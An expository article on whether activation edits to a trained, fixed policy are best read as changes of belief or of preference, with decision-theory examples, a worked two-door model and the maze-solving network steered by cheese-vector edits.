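# Observational equivalence of belief edits and preference edits in a fixed policy

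## Beliefs, preferences and edits to a trained policy

The observational equivalence of belief edits and preference edits is a problem in interpreting trained artificial agents. When researchers alter a neural network's internal activity while it runs, the agent it controls may head for a new target. An observer can explain the change as a new belief about where the goal is or as a new preference about where to go. For many agents, both explanations fit everything the agent does in familiar situations.

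The terms "belief" and "preference" come from the way people explain each other's actions. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He wants coffee, and he believes that Starbucks has some and the office has none. Neither the desire nor the belief explains the trip alone. If Franz stopped going, a colleague who saw only that change couldn't tell whether he no longer liked coffee or had heard that the office had bought a coffee machine.

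*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a case of this kind in a network that steers an agent through a maze towards cheese. The researchers left the cheese where it was and set one of the 32,768 numbers at one stage of the network's computation to +5.5. The agent often ignored the cheese and walked to an empty part of the maze whose position matched the altered number. Observers disagree about whether the agent now believes the cheese is there or now wants to be there, and Mini and colleagues use language that suits both readings. They write that after a closely related edit the network "behaves as if the cheese were at that location", but they also describe their edits as working through an "internal motivational API" (an API is the set of controls that software offers to other programs).

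### Policies and edits

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for each input. The input can be the whole history of what the agent has seen and done, as in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), or the inputs the agent has at the moment of decision, as in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025). A policy that depends only on the current input is a *reactive policy*. The maze network is reactive, so the same picture of the maze always produces the same action probabilities, whatever came before it.

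An agent with memory could walk to the place where it expects cheese, find none, and search elsewhere from then on. That search would be decent evidence that the edit had changed a belief. A reactive agent cannot provide this evidence because it cannot remember that the cheese was missing.

A *fixed policy* is a trained policy that no longer learns. Its *training distribution* is the set of situations it was trained on and how often each occurred. The maze network was trained on randomly generated mazes with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five corner, so a maze with cheese at the bottom left is outside its training distribution.

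A network's *activations* are the values it computes between input and output, and its weights are the parameters that training adjusts. An *activation edit* changes some activations while the network runs and leaves the weights alone. Levine describes two common forms. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, and patching replaces some of them with the values they take on a different input. Setting a single activation to +5.5 by hand is a cruder version of the same operation. While the edit is in place, the agent has a different fixed policy, which an outside observer sees as a different mapping from inputs to actions.

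A *belief edit* is an edit best described as changing the probabilities the agent assigns to states of the world, and a *preference edit* is one best described as changing how much the agent values outcomes. Most of the difficulty is in saying what "best" means, which depends on what one takes beliefs and preferences to be.

Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that decision theorists often use "preference" alone to mean preferences over actions, while economists who apply expected-utility models mean preferences over outcomes. Only the outcome sense is useful here, because in the action sense every successful edit would trivially be a preference edit. For example, a maze agent that turns left where it used to turn right has changed its ranking of actions, whether the edit changed its beliefs or its preferences over outcomes.

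### The expected-utility rule

The standard way to combine a belief and a preference into an action is the expected-utility rule:

$$a^*(o) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} p(s \mid o)\, u(s,a)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, the agent's current input. Each $s$ is a state of the world, a fact that affects the result but that the agent doesn't control, such as the location of the cheese. The agent assigns probability $p(s \mid o)$ to state $s$ after observing $o$. Each $a$ is an available action, and the utility $u(s,a)$ is a number for how good the result is for the agent if it does $a$ in state $s$. The sum $\sum_s p(s \mid o)\,u(s,a)$ over all states is the expected utility of $a$, and $\arg\max_a$ picks the action with the highest expected utility, called $a^*(o)$. This form of the rule assumes that the choice of action doesn't affect which state is true. It also allows the same prize to be worth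 more in one state than in another, which economists call *state-dependent utility*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Taking an umbrella keeps the walker dry and is worth 5 whatever the weather. Without it, getting wet is worth 0 and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

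Suppose that two such walkers, Ana and Ben, start leaving their umbrellas at home. Ana has lowered her probability of rain to 0.4, so leaving the umbrella is worth 6 to her, against 5 for taking it. Ben still puts the probability at 0.6, but his tastes have shifted to the encyclopedia's alternative set of utilities: 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet, and 8 for walking dry and unencumbered. Leaving it is worth 4.4 to him, against 4 for taking it. Ana's $p$ changed and Ben's $u$ changed, but the action depends on $p$ and $u$ only through the sum of their products, so a change in either can produce the same new choice.

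The rule is used here only to identify two separate places, $p$ and $u$, where a change could have happened. This doesn't require any person or network to compute the sum. The encyclopedia's entry describes the rule as a theory of how people should choose, and says that it predicts their real choices badly in many situations. Levine objects that exact calculation of this kind would need unlimited computing power.

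### One set of data, two explanations

A shopper stops buying a detergent she has bought for years. She may have come to think that the manufacturer has cut the quality, or she may think the detergent is as good as ever but have grown tired of the scent. Her receipts look the same in both cases.

Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same data in every observed situation. Data from new situations can distinguish explanations that were previously equivalent. If a trusted magazine reports that the quality never fell, the shopper with the mistaken belief should come back, but the shopper who dislikes the scent should not. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The shopper's opinion of the detergent's quality is not identifiable from her receipts. It could become identifiable if she answered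 a survey, or if the analyst assumed that nobody's taste in scent ever changes, though that assumption may be false.

Marketing researchers face this problem too. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, review two decades of models in which consumers choose on perceived quality and revise their perceptions through use and advertising. They warn that data on purchases and exposure to information may not be enough to distinguish rival accounts of the learning, since several can fit about equally well. Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012), in *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, had both purchase records and survey answers from the same consumers. When they left out the survey answers, their model vastly overstated how much the consumers were learning, because it treated differences in taste as changes in belief.

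Manski gives a cleaner example, from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people like fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two utility functions (one purely selfish, one that weighs both players' payoffs equally) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer half. If proposers expect the chance of acceptance to rise from zero to one as the offer rises from nothing to half, the selfish type and the fair type make the same offer.

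He concludes that economists who infer preferences from choices have relied on an assumption about beliefs, usually that people's expectations are objectively correct, and have had great trouble defending it. Observing more choices sometimes helps, but where utility may depend on the state, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that even a complete record of an agent's choices fits its actual belief no better than it fits a different belief with suitably rescaled utilities. Levine similarly points out that an artificial agent's behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model (its explicit or implicit account of how actions change the world) with a goal. A related impossibility theorem concerns inferring a person's values without knowing how rational the person is.

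Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Doubling every utility, or adding 7 to each, changes no choice under the rule, and most economists would say that such changes have no meaning. The trade-off between belief and preference is different, because "the cheese is over there" is a claim about the world, while "over there is a good place to be" is a claim about value.

### Real parts or useful descriptions

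There are two ways to understand a statement such as "the agent believes the cheese is in the corner".

On the *realist* reading, the statement is about something inside the agent. Dietrich and List defend this view for economics and call it mentalism. They hold that beliefs and preferences are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either, and they distinguish the two by their roles: beliefs represent features of the world from the agent's point of view, and preferences motivate its actions. If they are right, the question about the maze agent has an answer even when no behaviour reveals it. To find it, one would look for a part of the network that represents where the cheese is and a part that drives the agent towards things, and check which of them the edit altered. But a small network may not have separate parts for these roles. A single activation might both represent a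 place and drive the agent towards it, and a realist would then have to say that the edit was neither a pure belief edit nor a pure preference edit.

On the *as-if* reading, the statement is a compact description of behaviour. Bellot and colleagues mention a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps predict the bear's behaviour without anyone having to find the belief in its brain. They treat AI systems the same way. Their mathematical model of an agent's beliefs has to track the agent's behaviour, but they make no claim about its actual cognitive architecture. Levine similarly appeals to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing goals and beliefs to it. On this reading, an edit counts as a belief edit if changing $p$ while keeping $u$ fixed gives the simpler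 and more accurate account of the agent's later behaviour.

If both accounts are equally simple and agree about every possible situation, an as-if reader can say that nothing remains to be settled. Dietrich and List attribute a similar position to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who treat two theories with the same implications for choice as the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that a theory's evidence is distinct from its content, and that a science's stock of evidence can grow. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived. The reply seems stronger for neural networks than for consumers, since researchers can already record every activation in a network. But the recorded activations aren't labeled as beliefs or preferences, so researchers still need a theory to identify them.

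Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers usually favour the realist reading and economists the as-if one. He argues that the realist reading is better for describing agents, but that the as-if reading is indispensable for advising them. Explaining an edited network is description, so his argument favours realism here, provided that the network has the parts that realism requires.

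### Why the answer matters in practice

Agreement in every possible situation is an extreme case. More often, the two descriptions agree in the situations that someone has checked and differ in others. Ana and Ben both leave their umbrellas at home. If they then see a forecast they both trust that gives a 60% chance of rain, Ana goes back for her umbrella, because at that probability leaving it is worth only 4 to her. Ben already expected that chance of rain, so he still goes out without his. Anyone who had confused the two would have predicted the wrong action for at least one of them.

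Mistaken beliefs and bad preferences also need different remedies. Levine describes a delivery drone that could carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. The pizza drone is dangerous if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. Correcting the map makes the pizza drone safe but makes the bomb drone more accurate.

Activation edits used as a safety measure raise the same issue. Suppose engineers find an edit that stops an agent from deleting files it shouldn't touch. The edit could pass tests in the original setting whether it lowers the agent's estimate that deletion will succeed or the value the agent places on having the files gone. If it lowers the estimate, the behaviour may return in a setting where the evidence of success is strong enough to outweigh the edit. Stronger evidence should matter much less if the edit lowers the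 value.

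## A two-door agent: one policy, two explanations

Ana and Ben made the same choice on one day but different choices when a new forecast arrived. A belief edit and a preference edit, however, can lead to the same choice on every cue the agent could receive. An imaginary agent that chooses between two doors shows how.

Cheese is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. The agent receives a cue, "left" or "right", which matches the cheese's position 80% of the time, and then opens one door. Finding the cheese is worth 1 and finding nothing is worth 0. The numbers below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in an experiment.

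Before any edit, the agent follows the cue. After a "left" cue, it expects a reward of 0.8 from the left door and 0.2 from the right. Edit A changes the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing a cue, to 9 to 1 in favour of the right door. Edit B leaves the prior even but makes cheese behind the right door worth 9.

Suppose the cue is "left". Agent A multiplies each door's prior probability by the chance of seeing that cue if the cheese were there, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the left door and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the right. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.31 and 0.69. Because cheese is worth 1 to A, these are also the doors' expected utilities. Agent B still puts the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2, so it expects 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from the left door and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from the right. For both agents, the right door's expected utility is 2.25 times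 the left's.

| Cue | A expects (left, right) | B expects (left, right) | Right-to-left ratio, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.8, 1.8 | 2.25 |
| none | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.5, 4.5 | 9 |
| "right" | 0.03, 0.97 | 0.2, 7.2 | 36 |

Both agents therefore go right whatever the cue, so an observer who sees only cues and doors cannot tell them apart. Editing both belief and preference can also produce this policy. An agent that has a prior of 3 to 1 for the right door and values cheese there at 3 has exactly the same ratios.

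Psychologists use this arithmetic in signal detection theory, which describes an observer deciding from noisy evidence which of two stimuli is present. As *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* explains, the best threshold for the evidence is the prior odds multiplied by a ratio of payoffs. This threshold is 9 for both agents (9 × 1 for A and 1 × 9 for B), so each goes left only if the evidence favours the left door by more than 9 to 1. An 80% cue, which favours it by only 4 to 1, is not enough.

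Both agents start to follow the cue once it is right more than 90% of the time. Two independent 80% cues that both point left favour the left door by 16 to 1, so both agents go left. By varying the cue's reliability, an experimenter could learn that the threshold is 9 to 1, but not how much of it comes from belief and how much from value.

An observer who knew what the agent valued could work out its prior from the threshold. Observers of AI systems often know neither the values nor the prior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, and warns that researchers who are unsure of an AI's goals and beliefs are missing two of the three.

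### The reweighting rule

The match between A and B doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let $p(s)$ be the agent's prior probability for state $s$, and let $q(o \mid s)$ be the probability of observing $o$ in that state. Choose any positive weight $w(s)$ for each state. There are now two ways to use the weights:

- The belief edit multiplies each $p(s)$ by $w(s)$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
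- The preference edit keeps $p(s)$ and replaces $u(s,a)$ with $w(s)\,u(s,a)$.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each state after an observation, and the expected utility of action $a$ under each edit is then

$$EU_A(a \mid o) = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,p(s)\,q(o \mid s)\,u(s,a)}{\sum_s w(s)\,p(s)\,q(o \mid s)}, \qquad EU_B(a \mid o) = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,p(s)\,q(o \mid s)\,u(s,a)}{\sum_s p(s)\,q(o \mid s)}.$$

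The numerators are identical, and neither denominator contains $a$. So

$$EU_B(a \mid o) = m(o)\,EU_A(a \mid o), \qquad m(o) = \sum_s w(s)\,p(s \mid o).$$

The multiplier $m(o)$ is the average weight, computed with the unedited agent's probabilities after it observes $o$. Because it is positive and the same for every action, multiplying the actions' values by it doesn't change their order, so the two edited agents rank the actions identically for every input. In the two-door case the weights are 1 for left and 9 for right, and the multiplier is 2.6 after a "left" cue, 5 with no cue and 7.4 after a "right" cue.

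The argument also works in reverse. If two priors assign positive probability to the same states, dividing one by the other in each of those states gives the weights. So for any full-support prior, some set of utilities makes it fit the agent's policy.

Economists and statisticians have known the core of this for decades. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, observes that multiplying utilities by suitable factors can offset any change in the probabilities that keeps them positive. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) cites a 1987 remark by the statistician Herman Rubin that Bayesian decision theory depends on the prior, the likelihood (here $q$) and the loss (utility with its sign reversed) only through their product.

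A change in beliefs can also have the same effect on behavior as a change in preferences when actions change the world step by step. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that without some restriction an analyst cannot tell truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs about what actions do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that knowing the reward makes it easier to identify the beliefs.

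### Where the rule stops

Changing the utility weights can't reproduce a belief edit that gives positive probability to a state the unedited agent considers impossible. Suppose there were also a cellar, and the agent were certain that it never held cheese. A belief edit could raise the probability of cheese in the cellar to 0.9 and send the agent there. Multiplying the value of that cheese by any finite factor would have no effect, because the agent would still weight it by a probability of zero.

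The rule also requires that utilities be allowed to vary with the state. If the analyst assumes that cheese is worth the same behind either door, B is ruled out, and a threshold of 9 has to come from a prior of 9 to 1. This assumption seems reasonable for cheese, but less so if the doors differ in other ways that the agent might care about, such as a cat that sleeps near the left door whenever the cheese is there.

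Both agents must also read the evidence in the same way. The forecast separated Ana from Ben because they accepted 60% as the final probability of rain, whatever they had believed before. An announcement accepted this way replaces the edited prior, while an ordinary cue only multiplies it. If A and B both accepted an announcement that the right door held the cheese with probability 0.3, A would go left, expecting 0.7 there against 0.3 on the right. B would still go right, since 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 is more than 0.7.

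Edits to perception are harder to imitate. Suppose there is also a faint "left" cue that is correct only 60% of the time, so the unedited agent gives the right door a probability of 0.2 after the strong "left" cue, 0.4 after the faint one and 0.8 after "right". If an edit makes the strong "left" cue register as "right" and changes nothing else, the agent goes right after the strong "left" cue, left after the faint one and right after "right".

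No change in preferences over states and actions can produce this pattern. With the original beliefs and any fixed utilities, the advantage of the right door over the left is a linear function of the probability that the cheese is on the right, so it can't be positive at 0.2, negative at 0.4 and positive again at 0.8. To match the edit, the utilities would have to depend on the cue, so that cheese on the right became more valuable when the agent saw a strong "left" cue.

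*A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, 2014) describes this wider ambiguity for human observers. For any one sensory measurement, the prior, the likelihood and the loss can each be multiplied by a factor without changing the observer's best response, as long as the product of the three factors is constant. Across measurements, a changed likelihood generally needs a different correction for each one, whereas a changed prior needs only one correction for each state.

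### Charging the agent to enter

A penalty that doesn't depend on where the cheese is can separate A from B. Suppose there is a gate in front of the two doors, with no cue. Passing through it subtracts 2 from the agent's reward, and staying outside carries no penalty. A expects 0.9 from the right door, so it stays outside. B expects 4.5, so it goes through, for an expected net reward of 2.5. Any penalty between 0.9 and 4.5 would also separate them.

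The reweighting rule still gives an agent that matches A in this test, but that agent has a strange preference. The rule multiplies the whole of $u(s,a)$, including the toll, so the agent must mind the toll nine times as much when the cheese is on the right. Paying feels like a loss of 2 when the cheese is on the left and 18 when it is on the right. On average, the agent would lose 10 by paying and gain 4.5 from the door, a net loss of 5.5. This is five times A's net loss of 1.1, and the agent refuses whenever A does. The toll test therefore assumes that the toll hurts equally wherever the cheese is.

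It also assumes a particular scale for B's values. B behaves the same at the doors whether cheese is worth 9 on the right and 1 on the left, or 1 on the right and 1/9 on the left, because only the ratio affects which door it opens. In the second case, B expects 0.5 from the right door and would refuse a toll of 0.7 that A would pay. If cheese is worth 1.8 on the right and 0.2 on the left, B expects 0.9 from the right door, and no toll charged without a cue can distinguish it from A.

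Tolls charged after the cue get around this. A would pay up to 0.69 after a "left" cue and up to 0.97 after a "right" cue, about 1.4 times as much. B's limit quadruples between the two cues whatever the units, because its probability for the right door rises from 0.2 to 0.8. (This takes an empty doorway to be worth nothing. If its value may vary as well, the tester needs at least a third input.)

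Charging for the cue can't distinguish A from B when the utilities are unconstrained. A perfectly reliable cue is worth 0.1 both to A and to the version of B with cheese worth 1.8 and 0.2, since it raises the expected prize from 0.9 to 1 for each. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (2024) proves a general result of this kind: for every prior that gives each state positive probability, there is a decision problem in which every possible source of information has the same value as in the original problem. What an agent will pay to learn something doesn't reveal its beliefs unless the analyst already knows something about its utilities.

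The file-deleting example also involved a state-independent value, since the value the agent places on leaving the files alone presumably doesn't depend on whether deletion would have succeeded. If an edit lowers the value of a successful deletion below that of leaving the files alone, no amount of evidence that deletion will work can make the agent delete them again. Without such a fixed alternative, stronger evidence would change both edited agents' behaviour in the same way, as it does at the doors.

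A more practical difficulty is that a network trained without tolls may not respond as either agent would. The toll might have no effect on it, and it would then walk through the gate as usual, which would look exactly like B's decision to pay. A tester would first have to check the unedited network. Without a cue, either door has an expected value of 0.5, so that network should pay a toll of 0.4 and refuse one of 0.6. If it pays both, the test provides no evidence about the edit. Training the network on tolls would help, but the same edit might have a different effect in the retrained network.

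Human experiments rely on similar assumptions, but experimenters have more ways to support them. Acerbi and colleagues list three: a theory of sensory noise can restrict the likelihood, the experimenter can assume that people adopt the payoffs the task offers, and measurements from other experiments or conditions can fix some of the unknowns. In their simulations, some designs for a time-estimation task recovered the observer's prior much better than others. In a speed-perception task, the recovered quantities were fairly robust. Their method lets researchers compare designs before testing anyone, and researchers could do the same for an edited network if they had a plausible model of how it chooses.

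### What noisy choices reveal

So far the agents have always taken the better door. Many models of choice allow mistakes, and mistakes carry information about how much better one option is. The usual rule is *softmax*, which gives each action the probability

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{\exp\left(EU(a \mid o)/T\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(EU(a' \mid o)/T\right)}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how random the choices are. With two doors, the chance of going right depends only on the difference between the doors' expected utilities, divided by $T$.

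After a "left" cue, that difference is 0.38 for A and 1.00 for B. At temperature 1, A goes right with probability 0.59 and B with probability 0.73. After a "right" cue, these probabilities are 0.72 for A and above 0.99 for B. The multiplier $m(o)$, which did not affect the ranking of the doors, does affect how consistently the agent takes the better one. Researchers can often read a neural network's action probabilities directly, without counting choices over many trials.

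However, B would reproduce A's probabilities exactly if its temperature were 2.6 after a "left" cue and 7.4 after a "right" cue. If the temperature is unknown but constant, the test still works as long as it uses both cues. From the "left" cue to the "right" cue, A's difference grows by a factor of about 2.5 and B's by a factor of 7. A constant temperature doesn't change either factor.

A different choice rule removes this evidence. Suppose each agent chooses a door with probability proportional to that door's expected utility. Since A and B have the same ratios of expected utilities, both go right 69% of the time after a "left" cue and 97% of the time after a "right" cue. So the tester needs an independent reason to think the agents choose by softmax before using noise as evidence. A softmax in a network's last layer isn't enough, because its inputs need not be expected utilities.

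Economists have met this problem in games. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but make errors, and each player allows for the others' errors. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that this model can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the unobserved errors. Testing the model requires further assumptions.

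Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how errors in the assumed choice rule affect attempts to infer a reward function, the numerical goal of a sequential decision-maker, from the way it acts. If the analyst assumes softmax choice with the wrong temperature, the inferred reward is only scaled up or down and still ranks all policies correctly. They prove that this is the only error in the softmax model that preserves the full ranking. If the analyst only wants to know which policies are optimal, the softmax model is robust to a much wider class of errors, roughly any rule under which the best action is the likeliest. But the standard models are not robust to any error about how the agent thinks its actions change the world. An analyst therefore can't count on inferring an edited agent's preferences first and working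 out its beliefs later.

Even when the choice rule is known, noise distinguishes A from B but not from every preference edit. Take an agent with the original even prior that prefers the right door by 0.20 when the cheese is on the left and by 1.13 when it is on the right. After a "left" cue, its average preference for the right door is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1.13, or about 0.38. After a "right" cue, it is about 0.95. A has the same average preferences, so under softmax the two agents have the same choice probabilities after either cue.

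Without a cue, the two agents differ slightly, with A choosing the right door with probability 0.69 and the imitator with probability 0.66. This is again because the imitator's preference for the right door is linear in the probability that an even-prior agent gives that door, while A's follows a curve, and the line can meet the curve at two points but not at a third. If the utilities could also vary with the cue, no number of cues would distinguish the agents, because, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability fits any observed behaviour perfectly.

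*Bayesian Identification*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, shows that random choices under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other, can identify both an agent's beliefs and its state-dependent utilities. If the analyst knows how the signals relate to the states, one source is enough. *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), UC Irvine's summary of a talk by Lu, gives the two assumptions behind such results: the agent updates by Bayes' rule, and signals change its beliefs but not its tastes. Neither assumption is obviously true of an edited network. An activation edit could easily interact with the cue, since both affect the same later computations.

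### Giving the agent a memory

Giving the agent memory seems like it should show which explanation is right. The agent now opens one door, remembers what it found, and walks to the other if the first was empty. The walk reduces its utility by 0.3.

After a "left" cue, A expects 0.91 from trying the right door first and 0.79 from trying the left one first. It goes right, and if it finds nothing it walks to the left. If the walk lowers B's utility by 0.3 wherever the cheese is, B expects 2.36 from trying the right door first and 2.54 from trying the left one first, so it goes left. B values cheese on the right nine times as much, but it will find the cheese in either order, so the size of the prize no longer affects the decision. The order only affects whether B has to make the walk, and B is more likely to avoid it by going left first because it still thinks the cheese is probably there.

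This is a rather good test of belief, but it depends on the cost of the walk being state-independent. If the walk costs B 2.7 when the cheese is on the right, nine times the original amount, then trying the left door first is worth 2.06 to B, and trying the right door first is still worth 2.36. B goes right, finds nothing, and walks to the left, just as A does. Both of B's expected utilities are 2.6 times A's, which is the multiplier for a "left" cue.

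To extend the general proof to an agent with a longer memory, we only need to redefine the proof's symbols. Let $o$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far, and let $a$ be a complete plan for what to do next, including how to respond to each possible discovery. Let $u(s,a)$ be the plan's total expected utility in state $s$, including all costs. The reweighting argument still holds as long as the hidden state stays fixed during the episode. A longer memory creates more possible histories, but for any given history the multiplier is the same for every plan. If utilities, including costs, can vary freely with the hidden state, we cannot distinguish the two explanations just by giving the agent more memory.

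Learning can provide evidence that memory within an episode doesn't provide. *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (Sohn and Jazayeri, 2021) used pairs of priors and cost functions that call for the same optimal policy, and tested how people responded when the experiment switched from one pair to the other. Someone who has learned only a policy has nothing to change at the switch, while someone who keeps separate models of the prior and the costs has to revise both. People behaved as if they kept separate models in an interval-timing task, but not in a task that rotated the visual feedback on their movements. Because this method depends on learning, it can't be used on a fixed policy.

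Memory does help tell the explanations apart when the rival explanation is a simpler preference. Agent C wants to stand at the right-hand doorway, whether or not there is cheese there. Without memory, A and C both go to the right-hand doorway after every cue. If they have memory and the cheese is behind the left door, A finds the right-hand doorway empty and walks to the left one, while C stays.

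If C preferred to visit the right doorway and then the left one, it would imitate A on this trial, but not when the cheese is behind the right door, because A stops there and C walks on. To imitate A on both trials, C would have to want different things depending on where the cheese was, and its preference would no longer be for the place itself.

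## A maze-solving network that heads for an empty square

The edited maze network, like agents A and C without memory, could be acting on a belief about the cheese or on a preference for a place. Unlike the two-door agents, this network exists, and researchers can test its parts one at a time.

### What the network learned

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that stay competent in unfamiliar situations but pursue a goal their designers didn't intend. In the basic maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent ignored it and walked to the corner. They also trained fifteen networks, placing the cheese for network *n* in a random free square of the top-right *n*-by-*n* region. Mini and colleagues mainly studied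 network five.

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and gives probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training lasted 200 million steps.

When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, this network sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally to neither. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes that had a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the walk from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight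 line between the same two points. The network was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was longer. The effect of the last distance is odd, because only the walking distance should matter to an agent that can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

That description is in terms of preferences, but the behavior can also be described in terms of beliefs. In training, the cheese was always near the corner. An agent with rather poor eyesight and a strong prior that cheese is in that region would doubt that it was seeing cheese anywhere else, and would trust its eyes more when the cheese was close by or near the corner. So the behavior of the unedited network already fits both descriptions.

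Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested these networks again on a few hand-picked mazes. With no cheese present, the agent moved up with a probability above 80%. In a maze where it had to choose between a step up and a step left towards its goal, it went left with a probability of 96%, so it wasn't just in the habit of going up. They wondered whether it treated the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. But when they started it in the corner, it moved left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%. Its most likely move was down, at about 51%, which would not be expected of an agent that simply preferred being in the corner either. These are single mazes, so they don't prove much, but neither explanation predicts all the results.

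### Editing the cheese channels

The 32,768 activations about halfway through the network form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels whose positive values follow the cheese when someone moves it. They used channel 55 most.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour by tracking the cheese, they recorded the eleven channels' values while the network processed a second maze, then copied those values into the network while it processed the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the copying should change behaviour only when the second maze has its cheese somewhere else. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests the channels also carry a little information about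 other things.

A second measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese in the second maze was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues admit that this is less than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They add that an average can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few changes at the squares where the agent has to choose.

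The activation they set to +5.5 is in channel 55, and they had tuned the value by hand on one maze. The edit couldn't send the network to every part of a maze. In the online discussion of Mini and colleagues' first results, a team member guessed that editing about eleven activations would send the network to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

To measure this more carefully, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the shortest path to it, which gives a typical probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. The difference compounds with each step, so the agent would follow a ten-step path directly about 1.3% of the time at 0.647 per step and about 2.6% at 0.695. Its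 chance of reaching the square at all is higher, because it can pause or turn back and still arrive. Real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The other edits add or subtract a whole pattern of activations. Let $h(c, x)$ be the activations at this layer when the cheese is at $c$ and the agent is at $x$, let $x_0$ be the agent's starting square, and let $\varnothing$ mean that there is no cheese. The *cheese vector* is

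$$v = h(c, x_0) - h(\varnothing, x_0).$$

Mini and colleagues subtracted $v$ at every step as the agent moved through the maze. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding $v$ made no difference. Random numbers of similar size made the network's behaviour incoherent, so the effect of subtracting $v$ isn't just damage to the network.

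At the starting square, the subtraction leaves exactly $h(\varnothing, x_0)$. The later layers receive only this layer's output, so they compute what they would have computed for a maze without cheese. Once the agent has moved, the terms no longer cancel, and only an experiment can show what the edit does.

The researchers made the *top-right vector* by altering a maze so that the agent could get higher up in the top-right corner, then subtracting the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. The unedited network often stops short of the far corner, but with the vector added it tends to go all the way. Subtracting the vector doesn't make the network less likely to head for the corner. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produces both effects at once, although the researchers had expected the two to interfere. They hypothesize that the network tracks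 how much priority to give the corner and that the top-right vector raises that priority.

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, later reported that subtracting the cheese vector works in much the same way in every network of the series that takes detours to reach cheese, not just in network number five.

### Belief or motivation?

When Mini and colleagues posted their first results online in March 2023, they suggested that channel 55 was part of the agent's cheese-seeking motivation. A reader asked why they didn't say that the channel encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese, the agent's model of its location should change, and channel 55 changes that way. Another reader was fairly sure that subtracting the cheese vector makes the agent stop seeing the cheese.

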